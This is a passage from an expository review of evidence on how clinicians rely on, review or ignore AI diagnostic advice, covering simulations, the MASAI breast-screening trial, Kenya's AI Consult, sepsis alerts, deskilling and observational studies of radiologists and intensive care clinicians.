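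Agreement with the copilot's right suggestions rose by 18 points, about as much as agreement with its wrong ones. The display therefore seems to have made doctors more likely to agree with the copilot whether or not it was right. They did better overall because it was right in 62% of consultations, not because they were good at telling when to believe it.

The study's counts also allow a rough estimate of how much seeing a wrong suggestion reduced doctors' accuracy. Doctors put the correct diagnosis first in about 14 of 47 consultations (30%) when the copilot was wrong but hidden, and in about 6 of 51 (12%) when it was wrong and visible. These figures come from subtracting the correct answers that matched the copilot's from all correct answers. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not plan this comparison.

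### How much weight radiologists give the AI

Researchers can measure how strongly AI influences doctors by asking them for probabilities, because a final diagnosis does not show how far a doctor's estimate moved. They can then compare that change with how far the estimate should have moved. Agarwal and colleagues did this in an experiment with 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a keynote in which team member Pranav Rajpurkar described the results.

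The AI alone was better than 78% of the radiologists at ranking patients with a disease above patients without it, and better than 90% of them on a measure of how far the stated probabilities were from the truth. Yet AI assistance did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. Since most had been less accurate than the AI without its help, most probably remained so with it.

The benchmark for their updating is Bayes' rule. In the earlier example, a radiologist who put the chance of a bleed at 20% should raise it to about 69% after a flag with a likelihood ratio of 9. If she raises it only to 40%, she has treated the flag as though its likelihood ratio were about 2.7. Rajpurkar's team called giving the AI's output too little weight "automation neglect", and used it to explain why the radiologists had not improved.

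Caution is sometimes right, however. When the AI tended to misread the same scans as the radiologist, the correct estimate in that example was only 43%, so an answer of 40% would have been nearly correct. Researchers using a Bayesian benchmark have to account for this overlap, or they will mistake sensible discounting for neglect.

Automation neglect is consistent with the evidence that clinicians follow wrong advice, because a radiologist can give the AI too little weight on average and still give it too much in particular cases. AI assistance worked best when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and uncertain AI predictions made performance worse. An uncertain prediction contains little information, so it should hardly change her mind. If she moves towards it from a confident, correct reading, she becomes less accurate.

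Rajpurkar therefore proposed dividing the work. The AI would read the cases on which it is confident, and clinicians would read the rest, seeing the AI's output only when they are unsure. This is a form of selective deferral, and the experiment gives a reason for it besides saving time. If showing all clinicians the AI's output does not improve accuracy, a hospital may do better to give many cases to either the AI or a clinician alone.

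### Why some clinicians gain more than others

Even if AI has no effect on average, some radiologists may improve with it while others get worse. Rajpurkar warned that giving AI to everyone could produce such "winners and losers", and a follow-up study found that clinicians varied substantially.

Skill seems likely to explain why some clinicians benefit more from AI than others, because less accurate clinicians make more mistakes that the AI can correct. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, an analysis of 52 clinical studies, found that junior clinicians benefited more than senior ones. In the copilot simulation, the least accurate quarter of doctors gained 34.8 points, while the most accurate quarter showed no clear change.

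The simulation's finding that the copilot helped weaker doctors more is less certain than it looks. The researchers judged each doctor's ability from only 5 to 13 consultations without AI. A doctor who did badly in those by chance counts as weak, and will seem to improve with the copilot even if it made no difference. The same problem affects the finding that the copilot helped by 43.9 points on the hardest quarter of cases and did harm on the easiest, because each case's difficulty was judged from about three consultations without AI. The study treats both findings as hypotheses for later research.

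Li and colleagues found little difference in benefit by seniority. Mid-career physicians gained about 27 points and senior physicians 25, and the statistical test for a difference was inconclusive. Seniority is therefore an unreliable way to decide who should have the tool.

Two equally skilled clinicians can also improve by different amounts because they give the AI different weight. A clinician who ignores it stays as accurate as before, while one who always follows it becomes exactly as accurate as the AI. To find out who benefits, a hospital would have to record what each clinician does when they disagree with the AI, then check whether the pattern holds in new cases.

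### Where the conversation breaks down

A clinician should have more chances to weigh AI advice in a conversation with a language model than when she is shown a number beside an X-ray, because she can ask for the reasons behind a diagnosis, object to it, or add a missing fact. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched 12 clinicians from several specialties think aloud while working through complex written cases with a language model.

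The clinicians readily gave the model details of the case, but they skimmed its reply, picked out a single point that confirmed what they thought, and moved on. They were using the model to look up facts and confirm their views, even though it had produced an argument about the patient. Joint reasoning therefore broke down when they read the reply, because they passed over reasons that might have changed their minds.

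Clinicians engaged more when the setting resembled ordinary clinical work. When the researchers presented the model as a specialist who needed a formal clinical note, clinicians considered its answer more thoroughly. Visual layouts of the AI's reasoning also helped them inspect and criticise it. But they disliked answers expressed as probabilities. This makes it harder to weigh the AI's answers as Bayes' rule describes, because a clinician who does not want to know how confident the model is cannot give more weight to its more confident answers.

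This study was qualitative and small, so it cannot show whether deeper engagement led to better decisions. Records from the larger trial by Everett and colleagues show that doctors can change their answers without discussion. Of the 43 answer-first doctors, 14 typed only the case and their own answers, yet all 14 revised something after reading the AI's response.

The software also sometimes failed. In 10% of the answer-first cases, it left out the required comparison of the two opinions. In another case, it described a patient with a temperature of 99.6 °F (37.6 °C) as having a fever, then corrected itself after a participant objected. The correction depended on a doctor reading the reply closely enough to notice the error, which the clinicians in Rahdari and colleagues' study often did not do.

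### Results across many studies

Pooled results agree with the individual trials. In the analysis of 52 clinical studies, AI could improve clinicians' performance, but clinicians with AI rarely outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of language models. In studies that compared clinicians, the AI, and both together, clinicians using the AI did not consistently outperform the AI alone. Documents were better with AI but still had factual error rates of roughly 26–36%. The three studies that measured time showed no overall saving. Wang and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

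The analysis of 52 studies also found a larger benefit when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output together than when they formed an opinion first. This seems to count against the advice to commit to a judgment before seeing the AI's output, although, as with the AI-first doctors, it may only mean that clinicians followed a more accurate AI more often. Separate results for the cases in which the AI was wrong would make the finding more useful.

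Some studies combine the AI's and the clinician's judgments without asking the clinician to choose between them. *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* used a formula that gave equal weight to the AI's probability and a senior clinician's confidence. The combination was right 98.1% of the time, compared with 96.8% for senior clinicians alone, a gain of about one case in the 100-case test. The AI alone scored 97%, but that is an average over several datasets, so the study does not show that the combination was better than the AI on the same cases.

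Clinicians can also help the AI. *Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions* describes a 2025 study by Lam and colleagues in which the pooled opinions of several clinicians improved language models' rankings of possible diagnoses. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI tended to repeat the diagnoses the doctor had entered, so a single doctor's opinion may have a different effect.

### Why the team falls short of the AI

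One possible explanation is that clinicians anchor on their first view and reject advice that contradicts it. Goh and colleagues suggested this after the 2024 trial, but Sánchez notes that they did not test it. Later results are consistent with this explanation. In Li and colleagues' study, physicians committed to a diagnosis before seeing the answer of a model that was right 90% of the time. Mid-career physicians' final accuracy was still 21 points below the model's, and senior physicians' was 7 points below. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who saw the AI's answer before forming their own made better final decisions.

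Anchoring is hard to distinguish from distrust, though. Li and colleagues told the physicians that the model's suggestions might be incomplete or wrong, and a physician who has never seen the model's success rate has some reason to prefer her own diagnosis. Similarly, the term "automation neglect" describes how little weight radiologists gave the AI, but doesn't explain whether they were attached to their own readings or doubted the software.

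Doctors may also have used the tool badly. This fits the 2024 trial, where they decided for themselves what to ask GPT-4. Doctors scored higher in Everett and colleagues' trial, where they pasted in the whole case and the system followed set instructions, which suggests that better use helps. Poor prompting cannot be the whole explanation, because the radiologists and the orthopaedic physicians were shown the AI's answer without having to write any prompts and still made too little use of it.

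The test cases may also favour the model. Written cases summarise the findings neatly, and language models learn from many such texts. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that this may have given the AI an advantage. The orthopaedic cases came from standardised descriptions in a rare-disease registry, which may be clearer than what a patient says in a consultation. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) cites an evaluation in which language models did worse at listing possible diagnoses from incomplete information. When the copilot worked from live conversations, its main suggestion was wrong in 38% of consultations, and it did not detectably outperform the doctors.

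Favourable cases explain the AI's high scores, but not why doctors who could see its correct answers did not adopt them. The marking scheme may explain a little more of the gap between the doctors' scores and the AI's, because the diagnostic trials gave points for written evidence for and against each diagnosis. A doctor who agreed with the AI but wrote less could score lower.

The best-supported explanation for the gap on a given set of cases is therefore that doctors give good advice too little weight. The choice of cases probably also makes the AI's lead look larger than it would be in a clinic. The remedy depends on why doctors discount the advice. If they anchor on their own first diagnosis, showing the AI's answer earlier should help, but if they distrust the AI, they need reliable figures on how often it is right. An experiment could separate these two causes by showing doctors identical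 advice before or after they make their own diagnosis, and telling half of them that it came from a specialist.

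## Trials and patient records from real clinics and hospitals

When clinicians use AI on real patients, researchers can measure outcomes that matter to those patients, such as missed cancers and deaths. They usually learn less about how the clinicians reached their decisions, because the right answer for a real patient isn't known in advance and few hospitals record what a clinician thought before she saw the AI's output. Most studies of routine care therefore compare one way of organising the work with another, and any difference in outcome reflects both the software and everything else that changed with it.

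### Breast screening

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify the mammograms that need only one reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious findings on the images. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes the sorting rule, under which one radiologist read mammograms scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10.

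The programme relied on the AI to decide how many people would read each mammogram. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, and may have reviewed the AI's marks carefully or simply followed them.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are breast cancers that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results, which were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced fewer missed cancers. The raw count was lower with AI (82 compared with 93), but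 chance could explain a difference of that size, so the trial didn't establish a reduction.

AI-supported screening had a sensitivity of 80.5%, compared with 73.8% for double reading, a statistically significant difference. Interval cancers counted as misses. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity rose mainly because radiologists with AI found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel. With about 53,000 women in each group, that is roughly 75 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers.

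Most of the additional cancers therefore probably wouldn't have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early helps women whose cancers would have become dangerous later, but other women may be treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them. The panel considers benefit more likely than overtreatment, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Slow-growing cancers can also look like that, so longer follow-up is needed to tell which they are. The interval cancers are more encouraging, because fewer in the AI group were large (38 compared with 48) or of the more aggressive types (43 compared with 59), although Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive.

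In MASAI, radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI. If ordinary screening takes two readings per mammogram, the AI group needed about 1.1. The strongest conclusion from the trial is that a programme can save this much specialist time without a large increase in missed cancers.

The interval cancer rate doesn't show whether the AI or the radiologists missed those cancers. The software may have given a cancer a low score, so that only one radiologist read the scan, or it may have given the top score and two radiologists dismissed it. The second may be common. *Performance across different versions* looked back at Norwegian screening records and found that both an older and a newer version of an AI model gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers, though a high score doesn't prove that the software had found the right spot.

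In the United States, usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram. The software company DeepHealth used AI to add a second reader for some women. Louis, Wakelin and colleagues (2026), in *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow*, describe the system, which five radiology practices introduced at 109 sites. The AI showed the radiologist boxes around suspicious areas and one of four levels of suspicion. If the radiologist decided not to recall a woman but the AI had scored her mammogram above a set threshold, the software sent the mammogram to a breast imaging specialist. If the specialist also found it suspicious, the two discussed it and the first radiologist made the final decision.

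This comes close to a joint decision, because a disagreement with the AI makes people look again without overturning the radiologist's reading. However, she sees the AI's boxes before giving her first opinion, so that opinion isn't independent.

Louis and colleagues compared 370,692 examinations from before radiologists began using the new system with 208,891 from after. Radiologists found 5.58 cancers per 1,000 examinations with the system and 4.59 without it. They also recalled about six more women for each additional cancer found. That is a good yield for screening, since only about one recall in 23 had led to a cancer diagnosis before.

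In a further analysis of the same practices, McCabe, Louis and colleagues (2025) compared 60 general radiologists with 35 who had specialist training in breast imaging. They first presented *Multistage AI-Driven Workflow Improves General Radiologist Screening Mammography Performance* at a conference, and the full paper, covering 577,742 examinations, appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026. General radiologists' detection rate rose from 3.76 to 4.99 cancers per 1,000, and their recall rate rose from 9.06% to 10.40%. Specialists' detection rate went from 4.47 to 4.76 per 1,000. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* that the specialists' change was not significant.

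Under the new system, specialists also checked many of the suspicious mammograms that general radiologists had passed as normal. Some of the improvement may have come from this review, so the results don't show that AI alone turns a general radiologist into a specialist. Louis and colleagues say that they couldn't separate the effect of the boxes from that of the review. The review also takes a lot of work. Specialists examined 8% of all mammograms, so even if the review found every additional cancer, they looked at about 80 mammograms for each one. Hall notes that an editorial published with the *Radiology* paper raised concerns about the review's efficiency.

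The American evidence is weaker than MASAI's because nobody randomised the women or the radiologists. Anything else that changed between the two periods could have affected detection. The radiologists also knew that a specialist might check their work, which could have led them to recall more women, or to worry less about missing something. Neither analysis has data on interval cancers, so we can't tell how many cancers the radiologists still missed. Most of the researchers work for DeepHealth or advise it. The two papers also describe the same deployment, so they don't independently confirm each other.

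### Primary care

In Kenya, clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, provide much of the primary care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that checks officers' work during patient visits at Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Whenever an officer finishes an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, which returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a window that she has to read and acknowledge before continuing, but she can still reject the advice.

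The officer therefore commits to a judgment before the AI comments on it, as in a joint decision. She then chooses whether to consider the comment or just dismiss it.

Penda arrived at this design after less successful ones. Officers had to request advice from the first version, and they did so in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. Penda also considered running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The software gave too many red alerts when it flagged every gap in the patient's history, so Penda set a more lenient threshold.

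In the first large study, Penda gave the current version to about half of its officers and compared 39,849 visits. Independent physicians reviewed the notes from a sample of visits and found that officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that without AI, about a third of visits contained a diagnostic error and more than half contained a treatment error. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose officers had AI said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda ran the study with OpenAI, which makes the model.

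In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested the tool's effect on patients' health. They randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without it and followed 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others.

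After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were instead 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment accounts for differences between clinics and between officers, which were large because the trial randomised officers, who did not spread evenly across the clinics. At one clinic, officers with AI saw 1,088 of the 1,489 patients, and at another only 90 of 675. If the clinics where AI was common also had sicker patients, the raw percentages would make AI look worse than it was. The adjusted estimate is fairer, but it depends on the statistical model and is compatible with no effect. It corresponds to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients (range 13 fewer to one more).

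The evidence of improvement was much clearer for the notes than for the patients. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they considered the care appropriate were 1.74 times as high with AI for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. Yet officers with AI did not prescribe antibiotics or malaria drugs more correctly, or diagnose more high blood pressure or malnutrition. They identified slightly fewer patients as at risk of diabetes.

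This gap may exist partly because the tool responds to what an officer types. If she adds a missing detail to clear an alert, the record improves even if the patient's care stays the same. There was also little room for improvement, because about 98% of patients recovered without treatment failure with or without the tool. Officers in the comparison group may also have learned from an earlier version of AI Consult, which Penda had introduced more than a year before.

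Some benefits would not appear in such a trial. Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer who heard an unusual sound in an infant's chest and credits AI Consult with helping her recognise a possible heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. Cases like this are rare, and a child sent home with an undetected defect may seem no worse two weeks later.

Agweyu and colleagues also provide unusually direct evidence of how clinicians respond to AI advice in real care. An expert panel examined 1,000 red alerts:

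| | Share of red alerts |
|---|---|
| Advice definitely safe and appropriate | 49.4% |
| Advice mostly safe and appropriate | 42.4% |
| Advice neutral | 4.0% |
| Advice somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 4.2% |
| Officer followed the advice fully | 19.5% |
| Officer followed it partly | 57.3% |
| Officer did not follow it | 23.2% |

The advice was at least mostly sound in 92% of cases, but officers followed it fully in only about 20%. The panel considered the officer's response justified in 28% of cases. Even if all the cases of full compliance were among the unjustified responses, officers departed from the advice without good reason in at least 521 of 1,000 alerts. Under-reliance was therefore a much bigger problem than over-reliance in these alerts, as it was among the physicians who used CORA. The panel may have been too strict, because records don't always include an officer's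 reasons, such as that a patient couldn't pay for a test or had already refused a referral.

A study of red alerts can't show how often officers miss errors after the software gives them a green tick. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* also cautions that the findings may not apply to richer countries, where the usual standard of care is higher.

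### Referral to a specialist

PreA is a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist. It then writes a report with the patient's history, possible diagnoses, and suggested tests and treatments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested it at two hospitals in western China, with 111 specialists and 2,069 patients. The researchers randomly assigned patients to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or see the specialist without it.

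Specialists' consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when patients had used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes when they had not used it. Specialists rated PreA's reports as far more helpful than the usual ones, but the usual ones contained only the patient's age and sex. The trial did not measure whether patients received the right diagnosis or recovered sooner, so it can't show whether the shorter consultations were as good as the longer ones.

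Specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on each PreA report, long enough to read a suggested diagnosis but not to check it against the history. They could still check it by questioning the patient, and the researchers looked for signs that the specialists had instead adopted the AI's conclusions.

To test whether specialists had been copying the PreA chatbot, the researchers trained a program to tell 576 notes about patients who had used it from 300 notes about patients who hadn't. Copying should have made the notes systematically different, but the program did no better than chance. The number of diagnoses, tests or treatments also didn't differ significantly between the groups. The researchers call this compelling evidence that doctors did not adopt the AI's content directly.

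The test is weaker than it appears, because specialists could not paste the report's text into their notes. The researchers had them view it on the patient's phone to prevent copying. If a specialist accepted the AI's diagnosis and typed it in her own words, her note would have looked ordinary.

Another analysis compared each report with the specialist's note on the same patient. The diagnoses agreed in 66.7% of cases and disagreed in no more than 5.7%. In the rest, the specialist hadn't recorded a diagnosis. When specialists did record one, it matched the chatbot's more than nine times out of ten. They may have deferred to PreA, or most patients may have had conditions that both would have recognised. The researchers could have distinguished these explanations by having patients in the comparison group use PreA too, but hiding the reports from their doctors. In the simulated consultations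 in Madrid, where the AI's suggestions were hidden in this way, doctors often gave the same diagnosis as the AI without having seen it.

### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Busy staff must trust a sepsis alert enough to act on it within hours, and the Epic model's many false alarms show how that can fail. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed by researchers at Johns Hopkins University, had a better record over two years in five hospitals. By design, a doctor or another clinician who can prescribe reviews each alert and records whether she agrees that the patient may have sepsis.

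Henry, Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system*, found that TREWS identified 82% of sepsis cases. Clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those, or about a third of all alerts. The other 62% of evaluated alerts may include both false alarms and sepsis cases that clinicians wrongly dismissed. Knowing how many dismissals were right would require establishing which of those patients had sepsis.

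In a companion paper, *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* (2022), Adams, Henry and colleagues studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. Adjusted for how ill patients were, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did. Clinicians also ordered the first antibiotic nearly two hours earlier when the alert was confirmed promptly.

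The study compared patients whose clinicians responded quickly to the alert with patients whose clinicians didn't. It was not randomised, and every patient had the alert. Clinicians may respond faster when the sepsis is easy to recognise or the ward is well staffed, and both could improve survival without AI. A clinician may also confirm an alert about something she had already noticed. The result supports responding promptly to a credible alert, but the benefit of installing the system could be much smaller than 3.3 points.

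### Performance after the AI is switched off

A clinician who uses AI every day may become worse at the task without it, a negative skilling effect that Wang and Baiocchi describe. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark possible growths on the screen as the camera moves.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is a retrospective study of records from four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. Afterwards, doctors there performed some colonoscopies with AI and others without it, depending on the date. The study compared only the colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before and the three months after the system arrived. The share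 of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) that remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The fall is large enough to matter, but AI may not have caused it. The two periods involved different patients, who may have differed in ways other than age and sex. The centres also became much busier, going from 795 colonoscopies in the first three months to nearly 1,400 in the next three, including those done with AI. Hurried doctors find fewer adenomas whether or not they've used AI. A comparison with similar centres that had no AI would have shown whether detection was falling there too.

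Even if AI was responsible, three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become used to waiting for a prompt and searched less carefully. That would be just as bad for patients on a day without AI, but easier to reverse. A reminder or a few days of unaided practice might be enough.

The Kenyan study by Korom and colleagues suggests the opposite. The share of visits in which an officer's entries triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% as officers used the tool. Korom and colleagues suggest that officers learned to avoid the errors before the AI pointed them out, but the officers may also just have learned what to type to avoid an alert. It's plausible that AI Consult would teach clinicians more than a colonoscopy tool would, because AI Consult explains its alerts while the colonoscopy tool only draws a box showing where to look. But the officers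 still had the tool when the alerts declined, so the study didn't test what they could do without it.

To replicate either finding convincingly, researchers would need to run the staggered trial that Wang and Baiocchi propose, in which some clinicians lose the AI partway through. They would also have to keep testing those clinicians for some weeks afterward, to distinguish a lost skill from a habit.

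### Records that would show how clinicians used the AI

Like a signed report, the outcomes in MASAI and most of the other studies don't reveal whether clinicians relied on the AI, reviewed its output or decided jointly with it. Hospitals could learn more from the software they already use, if it recorded the right things:

| What the software records | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The clinician's own judgment, saved before the AI's output appears | Whether she had formed an opinion, and whether the AI changed it |
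| When the output appeared and whether she opened it | Whether the advice could have influenced her |
| Which images or results she opened afterwards, and for how long | Whether she checked the advice against the evidence |
| Her final decision and her reason for any override | Which advice she rejected, and why |
| The patient's later diagnosis | Whether she was right to accept or reject it |

AI Consult comes closest to this. In its audit of the first version, Penda compared the record before the advice, the advice and the final record for 100 visits. Researchers can use records like these to calculate *a* and *s*, the two shares in the 100-case example, once they know the right answer for each patient.

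Researchers would still have to interpret what happened between the alert and the clinician's decision. Suppose a red alert advises a clinician to stop an antibiotic. If she deletes the prescription four seconds later, she probably relied on the AI. If she first reopens the examination notes and adds the patient's temperature, she probably reviewed the advice. Neither inference is certain. An experienced clinician, for example, may see in four seconds that the alert is right. For images, researchers can also track where a radiologist looks, as in the study reported in RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025). Few departments would put eye trackers on every workstation, but viewing software can record which images a radiologist opens and enlarges.

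Hospitals could also hide the AI's output for a random sample of patients, as the Madrid researchers did in their simulation. This is easier to justify before a tool has been shown to help, because hiding its advice after that could deprive patients of a benefit.

Errors that the AI fails to flag will remain hard to study even with perfect records, because each clinician meets few of them. In the Norwegian data, the older version of the software gave less than the top score to about 13% of the cancers radiologists had found at screening. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year, with about six cancers per 1,000, would find around four such cancers a year. A change from three one year to five the next could be luck. A screening programme would have to combine the records of many radiologists over several years to learn whether they are becoming worse at finding the cancers the software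 scores low.

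## What observation, interviews and surveys show about daily use

Software records can show how long a radiologist kept a scan open, but not why she overruled the AI's flag on it. To find that out, researchers have to observe clinicians at work or ask them. Observation shows what clinicians do, though they may act differently when they know they are being watched. Interviews and surveys show what clinicians believe about their own practice and their colleagues, which can be quite different from what happens.

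### Three radiology departments

In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied 40 radiologists at a large US teaching hospital for ten months from January 2019. The researchers spent more than 500 hours in three departments, took notes on over 1,000 cases and held 33 interviews. Many of the radiologists taught students as they worked, so they often explained their reasoning aloud.

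Of three departments, one used AI to look for lung cancer on CT scans, another to look for breast cancer on mammograms, and the third to estimate children's bone age from X-rays. All three tools used neural networks, had good published accuracy figures and provided no explanation of their results. Radiologists in every department formed their own opinion first and then clicked to see the AI's result, which often differed from theirs.

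Only the chest radiologists regularly let the AI influence their final diagnosis. When it marked a spot they had not reported, they zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and looked at earlier scans. In one case, the AI marked three possible nodules (small growths that can be cancerous) that the radiologist had not. After examining each, he rejected one and added the other two to his report. Another radiologist decided that two marked spots were normal bone jutting into the image. In the breast and bone-age departments, radiologists mostly ignored the AI's results or accepted them without much thought.

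In all three departments, radiologists therefore formed their own opinion before looking at the AI output, as a joint decision requires, but only the chest radiologists regularly made joint decisions. A radiologist who then accepted the output without thinking about it was still relying on it, and one who ignored it was working alone. Reading first makes a joint decision possible, but the clinician still has to address any disagreement with the output.

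The images may explain some of the difference between departments. A CT scan gives a radiologist more evidence for checking an AI's mark than a mammogram or an X-ray does, because it consists of many thin slices that she can view at different contrasts and from different angles. The chest radiologists also knew where they needed help. They worried about overlooking nodules that looked like blood vessels or lay behind ribs, and one said that he knew his limitations and that the AI made nodules stand out. Seniority and attitudes to AI do not explain the difference, because junior and senior radiologists used the tools in similar ways and attitudes were also similar.

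Radiologists were already overstretched, and they spent extra time checking the AI's output when it disagreed with them. When it agreed, they finished the report quickly and felt more confident. One said that if neither she nor the AI saw a nodule, she was comfortable reporting that there was none. That confidence is justified only if she and the AI tend to miss different nodules, which nobody in the department seems to have measured.

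Lebovitz and colleagues studied how radiologists worked, not their accuracy, so the study cannot show that the chest department's patients received better diagnoses. It also covers only one hospital and the tools of 2019. But the researchers watched far more real cases than most studies of this kind. The contrast they found between departments would be hard to see in a survey, because all 40 radiologists could truthfully have answered that they used AI.

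### Intensive care clinicians and a sepsis recommender

Doctors treating sepsis often can't know which treatment would have been best, even afterwards. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) examined how clinicians handle AI advice in that situation. They recruited 24 intensive care clinicians from a US academic hospital system: 15 senior physicians, three physicians in specialist training, and six advanced practice providers, who also make treatment decisions.

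The advice came from a version of the AI Clinician, a well-known model that learned from past patients' records. It sorts patients into 750 states by their test results and vital signs. To reduce deaths, it recommends one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for each state. No one had tested it prospectively on patients.

In video calls lasting 20 to 50 minutes, each clinician thought aloud while choosing treatment for four patients taken from old records. They made the first choice without AI and the other three with it, and the screen showed more information about the recommendation each time. The researchers picked moments when the AI recommended something different from what most clinicians had done.

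They found four patterns, one more than the title of the paper suggests:

| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did with the advice | Closest way of using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Kept to their own plan every time | None, or reviewing and rejecting |
| Negotiate | 12 | Accepted some parts, and rejected or delayed others | Joint decision |
| Consider | 3 | Followed it when unsure, and otherwise overrode it | Relying when unsure |
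| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of it every time | Relying |

These patterns match the three ways of using AI only loosely, because they describe people, and a clinician can change her approach from one patient to the next. Some of the clinicians who ignored the advice had reviewed it and gave clinical reasons against it, but the group did not mention it in three of its 21 decisions. The negotiators made half of their decisions without influence from the AI.

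Negotiating could mean accepting the vasopressor but adding fluid, or agreeing with the treatment but not the dose. One clinician did not object to the recommended vasopressor but would have given fluids first and added the drug within a couple of hours if they did not work. A researcher who counted only full agreement would record this as a rejection. *Over-Relying on Reliance* later argued that the usual measures of reliance leave out this kind of partial acceptance.

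Across all four groups, the AI had no effect on 45 of the 72 treatment decisions made with it. This rejection rate is high, but the researchers had chosen cases in which the AI departed from common practice, and nobody knows whether the clinicians were wrong to reject its advice. Agreement is also a poor measure of influence, because clinicians chose the same treatment as the AI 33% of the time without seeing its advice, compared with 42% when they saw it.

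When clinicians were shown which measurements had most affected the AI's assessment of a patient, they rated it as more useful and said that it gave them more confidence, but they agreed with its recommendations about as often as before. A hospital that surveyed its staff about such explanations could conclude that they were a success, even though they had not changed treatment decisions.

The clinicians often had practical reasons for doubting the AI. Eleven of the 24 wanted to examine the patient, for example by raising the legs or using ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help. The AI lacked this information, as did the clinicians in the study. The AI also planned treatment in four-hour blocks, while clinicians wanted to check an unstable patient after an hour or two. One recommended dose of fluid was so small that a participant compared it to sprinkling water on the patient. These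 are good reasons to be cautious about this model, but they do not show that the clinicians would resist a better one.

At a real bedside, clinicians could have done the examinations they asked for and settled some of the disagreements, but they would also have had less time. Thinking aloud for a researcher may have made them consider advice they would have skipped on a busy ward, so negotiation could be less common in practice.

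### What clinicians say in interviews

Health Education England, the body responsible for training NHS staff, interviewed people for a report on confidence in AI and asked how clinicians use it in their decisions. Some experts among them regarded AI suggestions as "equivalent at best" to their own judgment. Interviewees also warned that junior staff and non-specialists might accept the AI's answer too readily when treating conditions they knew little about.

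The experiments with wrong advice support the warning about inexperienced clinicians, but neither observational study found such a pattern. In the sepsis study, the two clinicians who always accepted some of the advice were both senior physicians, and two of the seven who ignored it were not senior physicians. Skill at the particular task may be what matters, and years of service may measure it poorly. Two dozen people may also be too few to reveal a difference. The interviewees were also partly describing other people, and it is easier to imagine a junior colleague being misled by software than to notice it in oneself.

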